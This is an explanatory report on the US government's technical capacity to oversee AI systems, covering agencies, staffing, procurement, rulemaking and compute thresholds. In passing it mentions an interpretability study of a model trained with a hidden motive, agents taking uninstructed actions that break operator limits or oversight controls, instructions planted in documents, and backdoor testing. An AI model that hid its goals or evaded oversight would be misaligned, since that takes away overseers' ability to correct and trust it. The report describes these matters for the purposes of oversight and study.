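# Government Technical Capacity to Oversee AI Systems in the United States

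## What overseeing an AI system requires

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means setting rules for AI systems, checking whether the systems meet them, finding out when one fails, and making someone correct the failure. In the United States, several federal agencies do this work, each with its own legal powers and staff. How well they can do it depends largely on their technical capacity, meaning the staff, tools, access and money that let an agency understand and check an AI system without having to take a company's word. Federal documents now often use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, with the same meaning.

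In a hypothetical case, a benefits office buys an AI system to review its files once a year and gives it the power to close the cases of people who no longer qualify. Some months later, people who do qualify, and who sent in proof of their income on time, start getting letters saying they have lost their benefits.

### How a model differs from ordinary software

If an ordinary program had sent those letters, a programmer could find the line of code that compares income with the legal limit and see what was wrong with it. The model at the centre of a modern AI system has no such line, because developers train it on examples instead of writing out instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes a model as a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Whenever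 the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that mistake smaller. After a very large number of adjustments, the weights determine what the model does.

Someone with access to a model's weights can read every number in the file and still not know how the model will treat a pay stub. The file contains billions or trillions of numbers, and no single group of them holds a rule about income. Developers have much the same problem. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

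Research has since made some progress. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, into readable sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe the activations in words, and another learns to rebuild them from the description alone. A closer match to the original numbers indicates a better description. To test the tool, Anthropic trained a small model to behave oddly in dozens of ways, all stemming from one hidden motive, and had an auditor look for that motive. The auditor found it 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. However, the descriptions are sometimes wrong, and producing them for every word of a long record costs too much to be practical. If an agency asks why the model closed a particular case, the developer may well not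 know.

The output also varies from run to run. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it usually picks among the likely ones at random. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that even when the software always picks the most likely piece, the result can change with batching, which is how a server groups requests for processing. So the system at the benefits office might close a file on Monday and leave an identical file open on Tuesday.

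*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much a model's behavior varies when it repeats the same task. Six models were given 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or booking a meeting, and every task was run ten times. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so any difference came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order in which a model used its tools scored 0.87 on average, and the details it passed to them, such as a date or search term, scored 0.69. The wording of the final answer matched exactly less than 5% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are both old now, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

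An AI system that behaves the same way every time can still be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A system that handles a given file correctly in seven runs out of ten scores 0.16. It scores 1 if it handles the file correctly every time, but also if it wrongly closes the file every time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), all four models varied on identical inputs across 8,000 runs, but on hard tasks 61 pairings of task and model showed consistent behaviour, and 52 of these were graded wrong. About 30% of those 52 were grading errors, and the rest were real errors. A tester who runs each file only once can miss intermittent errors, and repeated runs will reveal consistent errors only if the tester also checks whether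 the results are correct.

### Where a failure can begin

A model by itself takes in text or images and produces more of them, so it cannot take an action such as closing a case. To act, it needs scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffolding together make an agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components.

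Several parties stand around the software. The developer trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, here the benefits office. Another company often sits between them and builds the scaffolding, and the users are the caseworkers who work with the result. The wrongful closures could have begun with any of these:

- The model reads two weeks' pay as one week's, and so doubles the person's income.
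- The scaffolding fails to fetch a scanned document and hands the model an empty page, which looks like missing proof.
- The developer replaces the model with a newer version overnight, and the new version treats borderline files differently.
- The office instructs the agent to close any file that lacks proof after 30 days, forgetting that its own mail room takes 40 days to scan a letter.
- A caseworker files the proof under somebody else's number.

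Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a federal workshop, says that the behaviour of AI systems depends closely on deployment context, data and model components, so a description of the model alone will not explain a failure. It is also unsettled who should answer for a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it uncertain whether existing liability law can cope, partly because responsibility is divided among developers, application builders, deployers and users. More than 400 people attended the workshop in May 2026, and the future work that came out of it includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

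### The six tasks of oversight

Overseeing the benefits agent involves writing a rule, gaining access to the system, testing it, learning of a failure, tracing the failure to its cause, correcting it, and revising the rule. These tasks require different knowledge, so an agency that does one well may be unable to do another.

Writing a rule for an AI system requires knowing what the system can record, where its errors tend to come from, and what it cannot guarantee. A rule that AI systems must close benefits cases "accurately" is close to useless because nobody can tell from it what to measure. A workable rule might allow at most one wrong closure in 1,000, require a caseworker to confirm any closure that rests on a missing document, and require the office to record every run, including the model version and each document the agent retrieved. Rabanser and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation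 Administration requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, meaning that the same input must always produce the same behaviour. A drafter who copied this requirement into a benefits rule would exclude most current agents, perhaps without intending to.

Testing an AI system requires some statistical knowledge. If a tester checks *n* randomly chosen case closures and finds no errors, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. Supporting a limit of one error in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free closures, while an error-free demonstration on 50 files shows only that the rate is probably under 6%. The testing team also needs people who understand benefits law as well as engineers, because someone has to know the right answer for each file.

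The tester also needs access to the system as the office uses it. Testing the developer's model through its public website would not reveal the empty page from the scaffolding or the office's 30-day instruction. Car regulators can test the product more easily. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can crash a car with a dummy inside into a wall, then measure and publish the result. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this practice with the voluntary arrangements for AI. AI companies hold much of what a tester would want to see. Even with full access, performance on tests before release does not reliably predict performance in use. For example, results on clean, typed English documents are weak evidence of how well a system will read creased pay stubs photographed on a phone.

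Overseeing an AI system requires learning when it has failed. When an AI agent wrongly closes hundreds of benefits cases, the people affected do not know that an agent was involved or that others got the same letter. The office may see only that closures went up that month. To notice the failure, someone has to know the normal rates of closures and wrongful closures, and connect complaints that arrive separately.

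Oversight also requires agreement on what to report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set on its task, or the controls that keep it under human oversight. The benefits agent could meet this definition if it closes files that its instructions reserve for a caseworker. If a permission check blocks the attempt, the event may count as a near-miss, which is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that misreads a pay stub while doing its assigned job probably fits neither definition, even though the family loses its benefits. Actions that an outsider provokes by planting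 instructions in a document are also excluded, because they do not count as uninstructed. A reporting system limited to control incidents would therefore miss much of what a benefits regulator needs to know.

Root-cause analysis traces a failure back to the conditions that had to be present for it to happen. The investigator must be able to read the agent's records, compare versions, and tell a fault in the model from a fault in the software that supplies its input. The evidence is likely to be split among the developer, who knows when the model changed; the builder of the scaffolding, who has the logs of failed document requests; and the office, which has the files. If no rule required them to keep these records before the failure, the investigator may find none.

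The obvious test is a replay, which runs the same model again under the recorded conditions to see whether the failure recurs. Yagubyan calls reproducibility a prerequisite for root-cause analysis, but it is hard to achieve when an agent behaves differently between runs. One correct replay does not rule out the model as the cause. If the model misreads the file in three runs out of ten, a single replay will be correct 70% of the time, and five replays in a row will all be correct about 17% of the time.

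**Correcting it.** The remedy depends on the cause. The developer can train the model further or go back to an earlier version, the builder can repair the document tool, and the office can rewrite its instructions or switch the agent off. Whoever orders the change needs to know enough to judge whether it fixes the cause or only hides it, and whether it breaks something else. That requires testing again. More training on pay stubs would not fix a mail room that runs ten days late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a small number of models underlie applications across many sectors, and a fault in one can spread to everything that depends on it. If the fault lies in the model, other benefits offices may be closing cases wrongly too, and the agency needs a way to find them. Meanwhile, someone other than the engineers has to reopen the closed cases and pay people what they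 are owed.

Suppose the agent erred because a document request returned an empty page. The agency could revise its rule to require agents in every office to stop and call a caseworker whenever a document request fails. To draft that revision, it has to judge whether the failure was specific to one office or is likely to recur elsewhere, which requires comparing cases across offices and vendors. It also needs to act reasonably quickly. Leading AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years, so a rule tied closely to the quirks of one model may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

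### The federal bodies

No federal body handles all six tasks for AI in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops technical standards and guidelines, including voluntary ones for AI. Its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for national security risks under voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's primary point of contact in government, but its budget is only $10 million a year. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence and codebreaking agency, has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which NSA (2026) names as a partner in the October practices on incidents.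 The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes how the agency and companies rehearsed sharing information about AI security incidents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses. Sector regulators handle AI in the products and industries they already oversee, as NHTSA does with cars and the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and can recommend changes but not order them.

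None of the AI specialists on this list would clearly be responsible for the hypothetical benefits office. If the office handled food assistance, the nearest federal overseer would be the Agriculture Department, which runs that program nationally and would have to judge the agent with whatever expertise it had or could borrow.

### Using AI and overseeing it

Federal agencies are large users of AI, but that does not show whether the government can oversee the companies that build it, although people often cite figures on agency use as evidence. NIST handles the two jobs separately. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) lists CAISSI, under its earlier name, for testing models from US and foreign developers; the Information Technology Laboratory for standards and measurement; and a separate programme, Enterprise AI, for NIST's own use of the technology, including meeting transcription,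 customer support chatbots and staff training. An increase in the number of NIST employees who use chatbots would not increase the number able to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Several recent findings concern agencies as users of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of the Defense Department, counts 378 reported uses of AI there and finds workforce problems in the department's programme for responsible use. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports an Agriculture Department official's view of how staff cuts have affected human supervision of AI. For people whose cases are handled by an agency's own AI agent, these weaknesses may matter more than any others, because an agency that deploys an agent does part of the oversight itself. It writes the agent's instructions, watches the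 results and keeps the records. Some of the skills agencies need as users also help them oversee vendors, since someone who has properly tested a purchased agent knows what to ask a vendor.

An agency that uses an AI product can usually refuse to buy it or stop using it. An agency overseeing a developer has to examine a system it did not buy, obtain records the company would rather not share, and defend its findings against the company's engineers, possibly in court. Staff can be good at running AI tools without having done any of this, and an agency with few AI tools may still have investigators who can work out why a system failed.

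*GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032 includes assessing the use and oversight of AI and the effectiveness of AI regulation, and making it easier to hire AI specialists. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The office oversees the military's own use of AI, which the title does not make clear, so the figure does not measure the government's capacity to oversee AI companies.

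## Who in the federal government understands AI

Few federal employees could independently test what an advanced AI model can do. The best known of them work at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Other agencies also employ data scientists and engineers, but mostly to buy or run AI systems, and several say they have too few people even for that.

### CAISSI and its three names

The Biden administration set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it its current name on 3 June 2025. He complained at the time that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The center's mandate also turned more towards national security risks and foreign AI, according to the Institute for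 Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The center stayed within NIST, and the Department of Commerce said it would also work with the bureau that controls exports.

The second renaming followed an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order on 29 September 2026, the day it was issued. NIST last edited its topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), published on 12 October, uses the name CAISSI. The center's web page doesn't say when its name changed, but it must have been between 29 September and 12 October.

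Little else changed this time. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines super intelligence as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence. The parts of the center's mandate on working with other agencies and on international standards are almost word for word what the Commerce Department published after the first renaming, with "SI" in place of "AI". The main practical effect is that anyone following the center's work has to search under three names.

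The center's mandate is narrower than its names suggest. According to NIST, it runs unclassified tests for AI capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones, looks for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a model misbehave, and helps write voluntary security guidelines.

Congress has not written these duties into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. A commerce secretary can therefore rename, redirect or shrink CAISI without a vote in Congress.

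### Money and staff

Published figures for the center's budget differ because some include part of a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances agencies' computing projects. IFP splits the loan evenly between fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million, the figure Transformer also uses. The loan predates the center's first renaming and had a narrower purpose, to develop ways of evaluating models and help agencies adopt AI securely. The loan period ended with fiscal 2026 on 30 September. In November ABC News put the center's allocation at $10 million a year. The president's request for fiscal 2027 is $27 million.

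NIST's page on the center does not say how many people work there, but IFP's cost model allows a rough estimate. IFP starts from a salary of $195,200 for a technical employee and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $350,000 a person. It then adds 10% for overhead, and on top of that sum another 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. Each employee therefore takes up about

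$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $455,000

of the budget. At that rate $15 million pays for about 33 people and $10 million for about 22. The true number could be higher if other agencies lend staff and go on paying them, or lower if the center spends more than 8% on computing, which it might well need to. IFP also applies the same salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. Still, the center probably has dozens of employees and not hundreds, and they have to cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, foreign models, standards and meetings with other governments.

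Transformer reports that the center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. Some of the center's work supports that reputation. In July 2026 the center and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Transformer also observes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. Companies choose what goes into those documents, so they are weak evidence about the skill of the center's staff, but they do suggest that a few strong researchers can do only a limited amount of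 work.

The center also uses outside expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the center under a joint research agreement from February 2025. The answer to each question could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one. The center chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, and Scale provided the people and systems for building a high-quality test. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the company could do the same in any domain the government cares about.

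This is a sensible way for a small office to get more done. It also leaves some of the practical knowledge of how to build such a test with a company that sells testing to both industry and government. If the agreement ended, the center could still run DualChem, but it might not have enough staff to build the next test.

### Who directs the center

In April 2026 the center got a new director, Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic. The White House removed him four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall took over, left in July after three months, and was replaced by NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. ABC News reported in November that the center still had no permanent leader.

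It is less clear why Fall left. Khanna (2026) is a letter to Lutnick from Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It says in one passage that Fall resigned, but later refers to public reports that the White House had abruptly ousted both Burns and Fall. Bennet and ABC News both call Fall's departure a resignation.

The White House has moved closer to the center's daily work. In October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three would be a tenth of the center's staff if it has about 30 employees. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage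 the center six months earlier, which would have been around April, the month of Burns's removal. In November, two former officials, who asked not to be named, told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the center will lose its independence, and told the Associated Press that officials could now alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Earlier events give grounds for the worry. The White House had removed a director within days. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

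Others expect the center to gain influence, and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to AI decisions. Events earlier in the year support this view. When the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, the center appears to have tested the model concerned only days before it went offline, yet Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on what happened. It cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, which includes Cairncross but nobody from the center. A specialist who reports to Cairncross has a better chance of being heard in such a discussion than one who reports through NIST to the commerce secretary.

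Both readings could be right, because advisers can be listened to more and still lose the freedom to publish. The loss would probably matter more for oversight, because a regulator, a court or a member of Congress can use a test result only if they can see it and trust that nobody softened it. ABC News describes the center as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but no law gives its director a fixed term or requires it to publish, so this independence lasts as long as the administration allows it. The informal arrangement also makes it less clear who is responsible, since Raman is formally the acting head but staff answer to people outside the department.

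### The agencies that buy AI

Elsewhere in government, most technical questions about AI come up when an agency wants to buy it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), based on work done from October 2024 to April 2026, examines a selection of 13 such purchases: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of government. GAO's auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. They also interviewed officials at Commerce, mainly about NIST's work for other agencies.

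Officials at all five agencies said they had trouble getting experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because GAO kept the problems that most of the agencies had raised, sorted them into six areas, and then went back to check that each area was a problem at all five. The auditors also chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so readers can't use them to estimate how common a problem is across the government. The evidence on experts comes from interviews with officials and doesn't include a count of vacant posts. The individual cases are more persuasive because they show what goes wrong when the experts are missing.

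One of them is close to the hypothetical benefits office. The VA was buying a system called Automated Decision Support to speed up the delivery of benefits to veterans. Its officials struggled to set criteria for comparing the offers because they had too little technical expertise. A buyer without that expertise will find it hard to tell whether a vendor's accuracy figure comes from files like the buyer's.

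CISA depends on experts to check that the vendor of a system for detecting unusual network activity is doing its job. Officials there said a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity specialists had delayed the work after the agency signed the contract.

Maven, a military programme that uses AI to analyse images, began without well-defined requirements because the Defense Department wanted the technology quickly. Its officials later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries because the contracts did not say what the vendors had to achieve. They have since formed teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers, and are adding performance measures to the next contracts. A government programme can therefore build this kind of expertise, although Maven is a large programme and its officials learned partly from mistakes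 in its first contracts.

A lack of experts does not explain every failure GAO found. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought one planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. The terms of that contract did not let FEMA require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Better engineers could not have fixed this without a contracting officer who knew early enough that the terms had to include testing.

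Agencies also lose knowledge they have gained. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from images had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not write it down for their colleagues, and FEMA later extended its use of that vendor by a year. Staff elsewhere who use the same contract may have to rediscover the weakness, possibly after a disaster. The VA retired a suicide prevention tool in 2023 because the tool did not improve enough on existing ones to justify its cost. The agency kept no record of the lessons, even though it was buying other tools for the same purpose. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO reviewed required staff to record such lessons, but all four have agreed to change their policies.

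In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, told agencies to bring together experts in purchasing, computing, cybersecurity, privacy, law and other fields when they buy AI. This is good advice for agencies that have such experts, but it does not provide data scientists to agencies that lack them.

### Why the experts are hard to hire

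Pay is the obvious obstacle. Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a 15-grade pay scale. Its top rate in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, which IFP used as the salary in its cost model. AI companies commonly pay experienced researchers several times that, much of it in shares. IFP expects the center to need higher salaries for senior researchers and team leaders, and the law allows them through special categories of senior scientific posts and appointments outside the normal hiring system. These routes help a center hire a few top researchers, but they are much less useful if every department needs a dozen capable engineers.

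Owning company shares is a second difficulty. Federal law generally bars employees from working on matters that affect a company in which they have a financial interest, so a researcher who leaves an AI company to oversee the industry may have to sell shares or stay out of the cases where their knowledge would be most useful. The people who have inside knowledge of frontier models come from a handful of companies. Burns's removal suggests that having worked for the wrong one can end an appointment within a week, which is likely to put off other candidates who could earn far more where they are.

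The government's job categories do not fit the work well either. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, sorts jobs into occupational series, each with its own description and qualifications. It created a series for data scientists in 2021. The series for information technology specialists covers both help desk and network security staff. Someone who can examine a model's behaviour might be classified in either of these series, or as a computer scientist, engineer or statistician. Managers have to fit a vacancy to a description written for other work, and anyone who counts the government's AI experts from job data will include many people who lack the expertise and miss some who have it.

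In the traditional hiring process, human resources staff screen applications first, often by comparing résumés with the job description and looking at how applicants rated themselves. An applicant who copies the right phrases into a résumé can do better than one who has built a good test and described it in their own words. Agencies usually get better results when engineers assess the candidates instead, but this takes time from engineers, who are already in short supply. Federal hiring has taken about 100 days on average in recent years, and a good machine learning engineer is unlikely to wait that long.

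In 2025 the government also lost many of its technical people. Early that year the administration dismissed large numbers of probationary employees, who are generally in their first year or two and have weaker job protection. Courts ordered some of them reinstated, but others had already moved on. Agencies had hired many of their AI specialists in 2023 and 2024, so those specialists were more likely than most employees to still be on probation. Other employees accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay. GSA closed 18F, a team of engineers and designers who built software for other agencies and helped them buy it.

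OPM announced a partial replacement, the US Tech Force, in December 2025. It aims to place about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, in agencies for two-year terms. Advertised salaries run from about $150,000 to $200,000, which is attractive for a young engineer. The programme's stated purpose is to modernise federal systems and speed up the government's own use of AI. Some recruits could later become good overseers, since building AI agents teaches people how they fail. But two years is short for learning and doing oversight work, and someone who joins an investigation of a large AI company in their second year may well leave before it ends.

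### Who could examine a frontier model

As IFP explains, what a frontier model can do increasingly depends on its scaffolding, so testers have to experiment with different set-ups before they can say that a task is beyond it. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because the score alone doesn't show whether the model reached a correct answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty.

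CAISSI's researchers can do this work, at least for the dangers in their mandate. They would need help from specialists in other fields to judge a model's medical advice or its handling of benefits law. NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center very likely has people who can test a model's skill at breaking into computers, since the agency has long specialized in finding weaknesses in software. NSA keeps the size of its workforce secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many such people it has.

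CISA has security engineers who would understand the results of such tests, but it lost around a third of its workforce in 2025 and does not regularly publish a count of staff who work on AI. It also lacked access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could carry out large cyberattacks mostly by itself. According to IFP, CISA still had no access in the spring of 2026, several weeks after the model's release.

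GSA's staff are skilled buyers. They repeatedly test the performance of the leading models for USAi, a platform that gives federal employees access to several companies' models, so they can tell whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. They could probably learn to test for other things, but a test designed to find the best-value chatbot will not show whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. Maven's engineers also know a great deal about one use of AI, military image analysis, but have no authority over the companies that develop it, except as a customer. The VA officials who could not set criteria for comparing vendors would need outside help even to buy well.

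The FTC has legal power over companies but relatively little expertise in testing AI systems. In 2023 it set up an Office of Technology so that engineers and other technologists could work with its lawyers. The technologists can read a company's technical records, question its engineers and check whether a product works as advertised, which is often the central question in a consumer protection case. The FTC does not regularly publish how many technologists it employs. To investigate how a frontier model caused harm, it would probably have to borrow people from CAISI or hire them from outside.

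## How technical knowledge gets into a rule

Agencies need AI experts well before anything goes wrong, to write the rules for AI systems. A rule, or regulation, is a legally binding requirement that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a final version with its reasons. It may then have to defend the rule in court.

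Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, but a recent bill is detailed enough to follow through these steps. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and have that official write rules for the companies that train the largest models.

### From statute to final rule

Congress decides which harms the agency may deal with. The bill covers catastrophic risks, chiefly the risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The bill would not cover the benefits agent that wrongly closes cases, and the Under Secretary could not add it by regulation, however good the department's engineers were. To draw that boundary well, legislators need to know something about what models can do and how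 they fail, and much of that knowledge comes from the companies. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal legislation. In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that one of them, Anthropic, had also offered a draft bill.

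Congress usually defines the main terms in the statute and leaves some of the harder ones to the agency. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set criteria for a "substantial modification", a change to a model significant enough to call for a new risk assessment. Restyling the chat window presumably would not qualify, but giving the model a tool for running its own code might, because such tools affect what a model can do. To set the criteria, the Commerce Department could ask the researchers at its own testing center. An agency without such researchers would have to ask a contractor or the developers.

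A rule also needs a trigger, a measurable fact that decides whether it applies. The drafters have to know who can measure it, how accurately, and how easily a developer could stay just below the threshold. NIST is most useful here, because a standard way of counting or testing lets two people examine the same model and get the same answer. Since 1996, federal law has required agencies to use standards from private standards bodies where practical, but company engineers write much of those standards too.

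While drafting a proposed rule, the agency builds a record of supporting evidence, such as studies, test results and cost estimates. Courts have long expected agencies to publish the technical data a rule depends on so that critics can challenge it. This is hard to do for AI because companies treat much of the best evidence as trade secrets and the government classifies some of the rest. Agencies often hire contractors to estimate costs and ask advisory committees about the science. Federal law generally requires those committees to meet in public and have a balanced membership, so they are better suited to weighing published research than to examining a company's confidential results.

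The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment. Anyone can write in, but the developers have the most data and many lawyers. The agency has to answer every significant objection. For example, a company might object that keeping a record of every run would cost too much. An agency without an engineer has only the company's figure, whereas an engineer can check it in an afternoon by multiplying the number of runs by the size of a record and the price of storage.

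The White House may take 90 days to review an important rule before an agency publishes it. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to finish rules on developers' safety frameworks, on licensing outside assessors and on modifications. With 60 days for comments and a single 90-day review, the staff would have 30 days left to research and write all of these rules and answer the comments. A new office could hardly do that alone, so it would probably start from text that someone else had written.

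### Review in court

A company that objects to the final rule can sue. The court then considers, among other things, whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and explained how it supported the decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned NHTSA's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that set a threshold for AI models would need to explain in the rulemaking record why it chose that number and not, for example, a tenth of it. Judges do not have to agree with the explanation, and they tend to defer to agencies most on scientific predictions.

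Agencies have less freedom to interpret the statute itself. From 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a practice known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive, particularly where it rests on technical facts that the agency knows well. Congress can also expressly leave a decision to the agency, as the FRONTIER Act does with the criteria for modifications.

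The change matters for a phrase such as "trained using a quantity of computing power". Developers often have one model write training data for another, and a statute may not settle whether the computation used to write it counts towards the second model's total. Before 2024, the agency's engineers could have chosen a sensible answer, and a court would probably have accepted it. Now a judge may reject their answer. Legislators who want a particular result have to put it in the statute, which they can do only if someone has told them about the problem.

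### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The most widely adopted number in American AI law is 10²⁶. It refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer testing. It also advises regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

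Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

*C* is the number of operations used in training, *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Many models use only some of their weights for any given token, and *N* counts only those. To predict a token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of these weights, or 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4*N* more. The total is about 6*N* operations per token, so *C* is about 6*ND*.

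An invented model with 200 billion active weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data would need

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations,

about a quarter of the threshold. At that size the developer could use some 83 trillion tokens before crossing it.

Most developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to good results. Generating a token takes about 2*N* operations, and learning from it takes up to 6*N* more. Reinforcement learning on another 20 trillion tokens would add up to 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing the hypothetical model's total to at most 5.6 × 10²⁵, still well below the threshold.

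President Biden brought the number into federal policy with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold would apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The department proposed a reporting rule in 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. By then the number had spread beyond the order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in American bills to Biden's order. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the Commerce Department also used 10²⁶ in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules it later dropped.

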